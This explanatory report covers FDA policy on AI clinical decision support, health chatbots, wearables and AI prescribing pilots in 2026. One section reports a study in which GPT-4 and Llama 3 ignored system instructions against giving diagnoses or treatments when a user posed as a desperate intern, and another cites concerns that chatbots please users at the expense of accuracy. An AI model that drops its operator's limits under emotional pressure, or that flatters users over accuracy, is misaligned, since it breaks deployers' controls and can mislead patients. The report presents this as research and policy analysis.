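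Software that analyses the scan itself needs authorisation, even if its reports look just like those in the FDA's example. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to features from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. That status is meant to speed up the development and review of promising devices.

### Can a chatbot keep to the rules for non-device software?

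Weissman's research helps explain his doubts. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 would stay within the limits for non-device software when instructed to. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. They then asked it about preventive care and about an emergency such as sepsis or cardiac arrest, and finally posed as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do and needed help. They ran scenarios from five medical specialties five times each.

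| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the rules | Llama 3 answers that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the desperate intern | 80% | 36% |

Breaking the rules was not necessarily bad for the patient, because a tool that refuses to discuss treatment during a cardiac arrest is not much use. The researchers considered all the advice clinically appropriate, but their own table lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats.

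Much better models have replaced both of these and may follow such instructions more closely. The researchers also based their instructions on the 2022 guidance, which was stricter about single recommendations. The January revision would allow some specific answers, but answers about emergencies still fail Criterion 4.

The FDA authorises a device for a particular use, but a doctor can ask a language model about anything. Weissman and colleagues identified this mismatch, which does not depend on how good the model is. They suggest finding better ways to confine a model to its authorised use, or creating a new route to market for "generalized" decision support. One version of that route would assess the company instead of each product, though they doubt it would guarantee safety. In the published version of the study, *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (2025),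 they see a need for regulation if hospitals formally adopt such models.

The policy is harder to apply to informal use. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* notes that health care providers increasingly use general models for clinical decisions, although the models are not intended for this. A company that marketed a model for that purpose would probably be selling a medical device, but this is much less certain for a company that says nothing while doctors use its chatbot in the same way.

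### OpenAI's two health products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers on 7 January 2026, the day after Makary's announcement. The next day it launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, which answers clinicians' questions with citations and helps them write documents. The two products use similar technology, but the law treats advice to doctors and advice to patients very differently.

The clinician product could qualify as non-device CDS for some questions and not for others. If a doctor asks which drugs the guidelines recommend for high blood pressure, the product works much like the reference software that the FDA lists as non-device. If the doctor uploads a photograph of a rash for diagnosis, it fails Criterion 1, because the FDA counts any picture analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image. If the doctor asks about a patient who is going into septic shock, it fails Criterion 4.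 The FDA judges software by what its maker intends it to do, so OpenAI's description of the product matters more than one doctor's question. But none of the FDA's examples is nearly as open-ended as this product.

A chatbot for patients cannot use the CDS exclusion, because it does not advise a health care professional. But the FDA says its other digital health policies still apply, and in some of them it promises not to enforce device requirements. The wellness policy can cover advice about sleep or exercise. Under the policy on mobile medical apps, the FDA does not enforce the requirements for some symptom checkers, such as software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. The FDA still oversees software that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to inject.

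A chatbot can do all of these things in one conversation. Covington recalls that the drafts of the 2022 guidance would have spared some decision support for patients from oversight, but the FDA dropped the idea and did not revive it in January. The firm thought a planned revision of the mobile apps policy might clarify the line between symptom checkers and regulated patient decision support.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this disclaimer is not enough. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health. In their view, if the company does not stop people from using ChatGPT Health to diagnose a cough, diagnosis is part of the product's purpose.

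The FDA reasoned in much the same way against WHOOP in 2025. It later dropped that case under a wellness-sensor policy, which does not cover a chatbot that interprets symptoms. The argument is weak because a search engine doesn't stop people from looking up a cough either. Martin and Peile distinguish ChatGPT Health from websites such as WebMD because it tailors its answers to the user's medical records. That makes the answers more like personal medical advice, so their case is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for an ordinary chatbot.

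They also want the FDA to be required to act, but a court would be unlikely to force it to, given the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney*. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview. This accurately describes the agency's practice but does not establish whether the law allows it to regulate them.

### How safe is the advice that patients get?

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and presented each to ChatGPT Health in 16 versions. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had decided beforehand which levels were right.

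In 33 of 64 responses (52 per cent) to two clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The emergencies were a severe asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. News reports that ChatGPT Health missed half of all emergencies overstate this result, because the researchers also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and it did not underestimate the urgency in any of those 128 responses.

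The model seemed better at identifying emergencies that fit a classic description than those still developing. In the asthma case, it identified a build-up of carbon dioxide in the patient's blood but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. It also recommended more care than needed, usually a routine appointment, in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could safely have stayed at home.

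Its crisis warnings were inconsistent. In one case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A suicide helpline banner appeared in all 16 responses when the researchers gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when they added normal blood test results, which do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Across 14 such cases, the banner appeared for only four.

OpenAI replied that people do not typically use ChatGPT Health this way and that it is designed for follow-up questions, not single answers, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they gave one version of each of the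 60 cases to six other leading models. They varied whether the message sounded like a patient's and whether the model had to answer with a letter.

| Message and answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

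The scoring explains much of why free answers did worst. In the emergency cases, every free answer scored as not urgent enough told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no same-day level, so the scorers counted these answers as 24 to 48 hours. Many free answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present, but the test allowed only one message, so the patient couldn't reply. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, free answers did much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

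The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But seeing a doctor later the same day could be too late for someone whose breathing is failing, and conditional advice works only if the patient checks the right thing. The criticism is weaker for the finding about crisis banners, because nobody had to interpret whether a banner had appeared.

Tests of newer models have found fewer errors, though still too many for emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Large language models for late-life depression* found that ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases that called for one, Gemini in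 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. Both studies used different questions from those used by Ramaswamy and colleagues, so the figures don't measure improvement over time.

None of these tests shows what patients would have done without a chatbot. Some would have called an ambulance, while others would have searched the web or waited. A chatbot that sends most people with a serious problem to a doctor may help those who would otherwise have stayed at home and harm those it persuades not to go.

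ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, put misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI did so because the models are neither designed nor regulated for health care, sometimes give dangerous answers, and tend to please users at the expense of accuracy. The ranking is based on the judgement of engineers, clinicians and other specialists, not on a count of injuries. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, experts also worried about people who turn to chatbots for mental health support. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used them for this purpose.

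### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Some software now does more than advise. On the day the FDA released the guidances, Utah announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A clinician has already chosen the drug, and the pilot excludes riskier drugs such as opioid painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the software is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

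On 5 October 2026 Utah began a second pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Starting with acne creams limits the harm a mistake can do, but the early checks provide little information about rare mistakes. If the AI made a serious error for one patient in 200, there would be about a 61 per cent chance of no such error among the first 100 patients. That chance would fall to about 8 per cent over 500 patients, so the second stage is a much better test than the first.

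The change in supervision may also change the software's legal status. While a physician approves each prescription, Nolla can argue that its software makes recommendations to a professional, but it can't make that argument once the AI prescribes by itself. Utah can relax its own rules about who may prescribe, but it cannot waive federal device law. In January, Covington listed AI-generated prescription renewals among the products that the CDS guidance did not directly address.

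### The August discussion paper

The FDA addressed generative AI directly in a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency asked for comments by 19 October and stressed that the paper was neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the FDA's paper.

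The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It divides independence into four levels. The examples in this table are illustrative and do not come from the FDA.

| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Explains what a potassium test measures |
| Directs action | Tells a patient to go to the emergency department |
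| Acts under a professional's supervision | Nolla's AI while a physician approves each prescription |
| Acts autonomously | Doctronic's AI renewing a prescription with no doctor involved |

An output would be no less directive under this scheme if it included a line such as "talk to your doctor," which consumer chatbots often put at the end of their advice.

The FDA also suggests testing these products somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. A developer would first run the product through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as with actors playing patients or by running the software alongside clinicians who can't see its output. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* explains that the developer would test the finished product, not just the model inside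 it.

The dispute over ChatGPT Health shows how much the second step matters. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed the form of the answer, they got very different results from the same models on the same emergencies. A company could therefore pass or fail a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with patients.

Many developers build on a model that another company owns and may update without much notice. The discussion paper suggests that the model's owner could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA for device makers to cite in their own applications, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The device maker would still have to evaluate its own product and find a way to detect changes in the underlying model.

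The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The FDA would also need much better monitoring than it has now, because public reports of problems with AI devices are patchy.

The paper does not specify which generative AI products are devices, so it does not settle the status of ChatGPT Health. It also does not specify whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything the paper describes.

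### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the more detailed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports judging risk by independence and consequences but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise classify similar products differently. The Chamber also fears that abrupt boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the actual risk. The January guidance already has such boundaries, for instance between a heart risk score and a prediction for the next 24 hours.

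The Chamber objects to testing for "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather have developers show which tasks a product performs safely and where it fails. The triage results support this approach, because ChatGPT Health handled stroke well but not asthma, and a single score for emergencies would have hidden that difference.

The sharpest disagreement is about software that patients use. The Chamber asks the FDA not to presume that such software is riskier because its user is a patient, since information to discuss at a later appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a medicine today. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health, its policy director told MedTech Dive. The Chamber's distinction is reasonable, but the Chamber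 also says that risk depends on whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Usually nobody reviews a consumer chatbot's output this way, so the Chamber's own test would count many of these products as riskier.

Clinicians and hospitals are more concerned about who must keep the software working. Vaidya reported that provider groups want developers to be responsible for that. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in September that hospitals should vet AI tools, but that vendors must make sure their products continue to perform well, which in her experience is "not always happening". The Chamber, whose members include health systems as well as developers, also asks the FDA to centre its rules on clinician oversight and patient safety.

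Manufacturers differ in how much they need new rules. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that guidance specific to generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili of UpDoc, whose AI agents follow up with patients between visits, wants the FDA to lead because companies would otherwise face a patchwork of rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that most current generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to administrative work or established guidelines. For companies selling those tools, the January guidance may matter more than any future device rule, because it lets more products avoid regulation as devices.

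### What the FDA has decided so far

By December 2026 the FDA had not issued a policy specific to generative AI. In September a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI. A few generative AI products can collect data without premarket authorisation under a separate pilot called TEMPO. In early November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency still planned to develop a policy.

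That could take a long time. According to Covington, the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, it made policy through decisions on individual products. In 2020, it allowed one developer to plan changes to its AI in advance, well before Congress authorised such plans. Companies may likewise learn what evidence the FDA wants from the first generative AI device it authorises, before any guidance comes out, though makers of consumer chatbots would learn little from it about whether they need authorisation at all.

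## How does the move fit the Trump administration's deregulation of AI?

When Makary announced the two guidances, President Trump had been telling federal agencies for almost a year to clear obstacles to AI. The guidances fit that instruction, but it is harder to show that they resulted from it. Software developers had been campaigning against the 2022 guidance long before Trump returned to office, and the WHOOP dispute gave the FDA a separate reason to rewrite its wellness policy.

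### Orders, plans and strategies

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed an order called *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He made American dominance in AI a national goal and told agencies to review what they had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had already revoked. The review did not cover the FDA's 2022 guidance on CDS software, which came out a year before Biden's order.

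Trump signed a second order that month, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which is not about AI. Under it, an agency that issues a new regulation must identify ten old ones for repeal, and guidance documents count as regulations. Makary seems to have had a similar ambition for digital health. He said in Las Vegas that the FDA would eliminate at least half of its digital health guidances and described the agency's direction as "deregulatory", according to *FDA Overhauls Digital Health Oversight* (2026) in the trade newsletter The Compliance Signal. The FDA revised two documents and withdrew a third that week, which is only a start toward that goal.

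The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described health care as slow to adopt AI, partly because of complex regulation. It called for the president's budget office to work with agencies to find and revise or repeal guidance that unnecessarily hinders AI. It also listed the FDA among the agencies that could support "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI products quickly and share their data and results in return.

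The health department published an AI strategy on 4 December 2025. Most of it concerns how the department's staff should use AI, so it has little to do with which products the FDA reviews. Later that month the department asked the public how it could use regulation, payment and research funding to speed up the adoption of AI in clinical care. The FDA issued its guidances without waiting for the deadline for replies.

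On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the commerce secretary to list the ones that were too burdensome. The order did not direct the FDA to do anything, but it matters to patients because states are among the few remaining checks on software that the FDA does not review. A president cannot cancel a state law alone, so the effect depends on the courts and Congress. General laws on negligence and deceptive advertising are less exposed to challenge than laws written for AI.

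### What Makary cited, and what others inferred

Makary's stated reasons for the guidances were consistent with all of these documents, though he does not appear to have cited either of the January orders, the Action Plan or the department's strategy. In his video he said the guidances were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, Gonzalez and Newberger report. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) adds that he hoped to attract capital investment in AI and wearables and promised a new framework for AI that would be "smarter and more forward-thinking".

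A law-firm article in the National Law Review (2026) presents the guidances as following the administration's "promise to deregulate AI". Fierce Healthcare instead ties them to Make America Healthy Again, Health Secretary Kennedy's campaign against chronic disease. The CDS guidance looks like AI policy, while the other guidance, which covers products such as blood pressure wristbands, has more to do with Kennedy's campaign.

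In September 2026 the health department explicitly linked the FDA's work on AI to Trump's AI policy when it appointed Jared Seehafer, a former software executive, as the agency's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI. The department said the new post "underscores the Trump Administration's commitment to accelerating reliable AI innovation", according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. The statement shows how the department now wants people to see the FDA's work on AI, but it isn't evidence of why the agency acted in January.

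White House policy probably helped bring about the changes, given their timing, their vocabulary and the Action Plan's call to revise guidance. But the changes match the complaints of the CDS coalition and WHOOP much more closely than they match anything in Trump's orders, which did not direct anyone to reconsider whether software may recommend a single antibiotic.

### Kennedy's campaign for wearables

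At a House hearing in June 2025, Kennedy said he wanted every American to be using a wearable within four years, and he promised one of the largest advertising campaigns in his department's history to encourage it. He argued partly from cost, saying the country would be better off if people could get the same result from an $80 wearable as from a weight-loss drug at $1,300 a month.

Kennedy compared wearables with semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, but wearables probably can't produce the same weight loss. In a trial of 471 young adults published in *JAMA* in 2016, Jakicic and colleagues added a wearable to a weight-loss programme for half of the participants. After two years that group had lost 3.5 kilograms on average, while the group without the wearable had lost 5.9. In the main trial of semaglutide, people lost about 15 per cent of their body weight in 16 months. Wearables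 have improved since 2016 and may help in other ways.

His campaign also makes the accuracy of wellness products more important. If the government persuades tens of millions of people to wear a wristband, the same error rate will affect far more people than when only a few enthusiasts buy one. Many of the new users will also be less likely to own a cuff or to know that they should check their readings against it.

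### Less disclosure about AI in medical records

In December 2025 the health department also proposed to drop a transparency requirement for AI in electronic medical records. The department certifies records software, and hospitals and doctors need certified products to avoid losing Medicare money. Under a rule from the end of 2023, a company that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software must let users see how the developer built it, which patients' data it was trained on, how well it performed in validation and what the developer did to make it fair. People in the industry call this information a model card.

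The department's proposal is directly linked to the White House. Its title includes the phrase "Deregulatory Actions to Unleash Prosperity," after Trump's January 2025 order. The department presented the change as a way to reduce the burden on software companies.

The proposal matters more because the FDA eased its own oversight two weeks later. For example, a hospital's records system might include a heart failure risk score that the FDA does not oversee under its new policy. The developer can ignore the FDA's advice to describe its validation results to doctors, but the records rule binds the company that supplies the system. If the department removes that rule, a doctor who wants to know how the score performed in validation will depend on whether the developer follows the FDA's advice, or on what the hospital negotiated in its contract. Doctors may rarely open model cards, but a hospital's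 own analysts could use them to decide which tools to test first.

The proposal does not itself remove the requirement. The department can do that only by publishing a final rule.

### A payment model and a pilot

Medicare's ACCESS model is a ten-year experiment in paying for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. Its first cohort started in July 2026. Medicare usually pays for each service, but in ACCESS it rewards measurable improvements in patients' health. The model covers heart, kidney and metabolic disease, muscle and joint problems, and conditions such as depression and anxiety.

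ACCESS creates a problem for companies whose products are still unauthorised. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* (2025) explains that the FDA generally expects devices used in ACCESS to be authorised for their intended use. The agency therefore announced a pilot in December 2025, called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), that makes an exception for selected manufacturers. The FDA does not intend to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation and the rules for investigational devices, when ACCESS participants use these manufacturers' products. In return, the manufacturers must collect, monitor and report data on patient outcomes.

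A company first sends the FDA a statement of interest, and the agency asks the more promising candidates for details. It considers the risk to patients, whether it can reasonably expect some benefit, and the company's plans for data. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Manatt lists patient consent and clinician supervision among the safeguards.

The FDA named Dexcom as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot on 22 July 2026. Dexcom's programme combines glucose sensor readings with advice and "AI insights". One of its purposes is to help screen people for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, which the January policy does not allow makers of wellness products to claim. The FDA acknowledges in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices are effective for these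 uses.

Three more companies had joined by August, according to MedTech Dive. Cadence makes a tool for managing high blood pressure. SonderMind offers a smartphone app for adults with anxiety or depression to use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, overseen by a clinician.

Limbic is an odd choice because the FDA says it will select manufacturers based in the United States, and MedTech Dive describes Limbic as based in London. It may qualify through an American subsidiary. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* says the company could reach 34 million Medicare beneficiaries. That figure is far too high, because only people in ACCESS with clinically significant depression or anxiety are eligible.

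MedTech Dive reported in September that the FDA had included generative AI devices in TEMPO, and gave Limbic as its example. STAT News also reported that month on an FDA pilot involving generative AI. That pilot was most likely TEMPO, since Limbic had joined only weeks before, but it could have been a separate one.

The administration's supporters and critics tend to treat the TEMPO pilot and the January guidances as parts of one programme. pharmaphorum's *Dexcom is first to join FDA/CMS health tech pilot* describes the pilot as part of a "deregulatory drive" under Makary. Under both the pilot and the guidances, the FDA uses enforcement discretion to let companies skip premarket review, but it keeps much more control in the pilot.

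| | January policies on enforcement discretion | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether a product qualifies | The manufacturer | The FDA |
| Number of manufacturers | Unlimited | About 40 at most |
| Does the FDA know which products are involved? | Not necessarily | Yes, and it publishes their names |
| Data on patients after launch | Voluntary | Required |
| Where the exemption applies | Anywhere in the country | Care under the ACCESS model |

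TEMPO is closer to the sandbox in the Action Plan than the January guidances are, because the public gets some information in return for the exemption. The amount depends on the quality of the data. Suppose a company enrols 1,000 people whose systolic blood pressure averages 150 on the day they join, but some of them have unusually high readings that day and the group's usual average is 145. Three months later, the company will record an improvement of 5 points even if its product does nothing. Before-and-after measurements would not reveal this error without a comparison group. Companies may also prefer to enrol patients who are likely to improve, since ACCESS pays for improvement.

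### Access, cost and China

The administration argues that faster approval gives more people access to useful technology. Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, said when she announced Dexcom's selection that "access to the right technology at the right time can be life-changing" for people with chronic conditions. Mental health is probably the best example. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says its service responds to the shortage of mental health professionals. Someone who would otherwise wait months for a therapist might benefit even from a mediocre substitute. But a bad one could harm them, and the FDA is relying on the clinician who oversees the calls to notice if it does.

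ACCESS is a better test of cost than anything in the January guidances, because Medicare will have data on what it paid and whether patients' blood pressure or depression scores improved. No one will have comparable data on wristbands that people buy for themselves.

Competition with China is central to the Action Plan, whose full title begins with "Winning the Race". The FDA has used similar language, saying that its August discussion paper on generative AI supported a strategic pillar called "Innovation and Global Leadership". Competition with China is a much weaker argument for the January guidances, because they apply to foreign as well as American products. Samsung, a South Korean company, was among the first to benefit, and Chinese makers such as Dreame can benefit too. Easier entry to the American market may help American consumers, but it does not give American manufacturers an advantage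 over Chinese ones. TEMPO's preference for manufacturers based in the United States better serves the goal of competing with China.

### Fewer reviews by a weakened agency

Critics point out that the FDA was giving up reviews after losing many of its staff. In February 2025 the government dismissed several hundred FDA employees, including device reviewers, and within days asked some of them to come back. In March the health department announced about 3,500 more job cuts at the agency, but said these would not affect device reviewers. Medical Economics' *FDA leadership in flux* (2026) reports that many senior career officials also left, and that their departures contributed to leaks and dysfunction.

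A smaller staff could be a reason to exempt low-risk products, so that the remaining reviewers can concentrate on dangerous ones. But the January policies also require staff later, to notice when a wristband's advertising mentions hypertension, or when a developer claims that only one drug is appropriate although several are. Manufacturers of exempt products do not have to register, so the FDA has to find these cases itself. No evidence shows whether it has enough people to do so.

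FDA staffing had started to recover by the summer. In July, Representative Diana DeGette of Colorado, the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, said the agency was hiring thousands of people to fill critical gaps. She had been one of Makary's harshest critics. In a written statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), she accused the FDA of a "shoot-from-the-hip approach to policy" that had left researchers unsure what was official.

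DeGette's complaint was about unpredictability. Her main examples concerned drugs, and some involved stricter rules. Makary and a colleague had written in *JAMA* that the FDA would generally require randomised trials before approving CAR T-cell therapies for cancer, which use altered immune cells. The FDA under Makary was therefore less consistently deregulatory than his Las Vegas speech suggested. The device industry also had reason to complain of unpredictability after the FDA's reversal on WHOOP.

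Officials elsewhere in the department have also been keen to move quickly with AI. *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026) describes clinical AI as a top strategic priority for the agency that runs Medicare, with questions about evidence, safety and human oversight still unanswered. Patient groups told the FDA they wanted broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, according to MedTech Dive, while the FDA was admitting Limbic to TEMPO.

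### Where the FDA is still writing rules

The FDA has continued to add requirements and advice for the AI products it regulates. In September 2026 it issued rules for software that flags heart conditions. Software that does this by analysing an electrocardiogram fails Criterion 1, so the January guidance did not exempt it.

On 1 October the FDA published its guidance priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the top-priority list has seven documents to finish and one, on generative AI, to draft. One of the seven is guidance on how companies should manage AI-enabled devices over their lifetime and what they should submit to the FDA before selling them. The agency released the draft in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and Trump's FDA plans to complete it.

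The FDA does not always keep to these plans. One of the seven documents is left over from the previous year's list. The guidance on pulse oximeters and skin tone is on a second list of documents that the FDA will publish if it has the resources.

The lifecycle guidance will also not apply to software that the FDA has decided not to oversee. A program that reads scans may soon have to meet more detailed expectations, while a risk score that uses laboratory results can go on sale without FDA review. The FDA has narrowed the range of products it oversees and is still developing its rules for those that remain. This is deregulation for some companies, but those whose AI devices are still under FDA oversight may not notice any.

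### After Makary

Makary resigned on 12 May 2026. Trump told reporters that Makary "was having some difficulty", according to Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* (2026). The article lists unpredictable decisions on promising drugs among the complaints about him. Nothing suggests that the digital health guidances contributed to his resignation.

Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had been running the FDA's food programme, became acting commissioner. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that Diamantas had "no scientific or medical credentials" and even less experience with drugs and devices than with food, according to RAPS's *Trump confirms Makary is out at FDA*.

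In July Diamantas told DeGette in a letter that several of Makary's announcements were not FDA policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. They were the *JAMA* article on CAR T-cell therapies, another journal article on treatments for very rare diseases, and a question-and-answer document on faster reviews for favoured drugs. Most of this was not a reversal, since the fast-review programme continued and the FDA had already issued draft guidance on the rare-disease pathway in February. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026) noted the irony that Diamantas promised to return to proper procedure in a letter he did not publish.

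The letter, as Al-Faruque describes it, did not address the January guidances. DeGette's objection to policy by podcast does not apply to them, because they are formal guidance documents on the FDA's website. Her objection to policy without public comment does apply, but she is not known to have raised it about digital health. The letter is more relevant to what Makary said on stage and on television. He promised not to stop an AI tool for colonoscopy images, but the written guidance contradicts that promise. A developer who was relying on it now has even less reason to think that the agency will honour it.

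The device centre was also more stable than the rest of the FDA. The heads of the drug and biologics centres left in the spring, and the agency appointed permanent successors in September. Tarver, who took over the device centre under Biden, was still running it in July. Her staff wrote the January guidances and have to apply them. That probably protected the policy more than anything the acting commissioner did.

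Trump nominated Heidi Overton as permanent commissioner, but the White House withdrew her nomination in November after support among Republican senators wavered, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). On 30 November Kennedy announced that Sara Brenner would replace Diamantas, whose resignation took effect on 4 December. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports this, citing STAT's account of his letter.

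Brenner, a physician and an adviser to Kennedy, had served as acting commissioner in early 2025, before Makary took office. She had earlier worked on diagnostic tests in the device centre, so she knows this area better than Diamantas did. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts think her return all but ensures that the FDA will have no permanent chief for the rest of Trump's term. The law makes it easy for even an acting commissioner to change guidance, but one who works for Kennedy is unlikely to start by restricting wearables.

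Both January guidances appear to be in force in early December 2026, the CDS guidance in its corrected version of 29 January. The FDA relied on the wellness policy when it closed WHOOP's case in June, five weeks after Makary left. The priorities Taylor highlights for the coming year concern other documents, and Brenner is not known to have commented on either guidance since her appointment.
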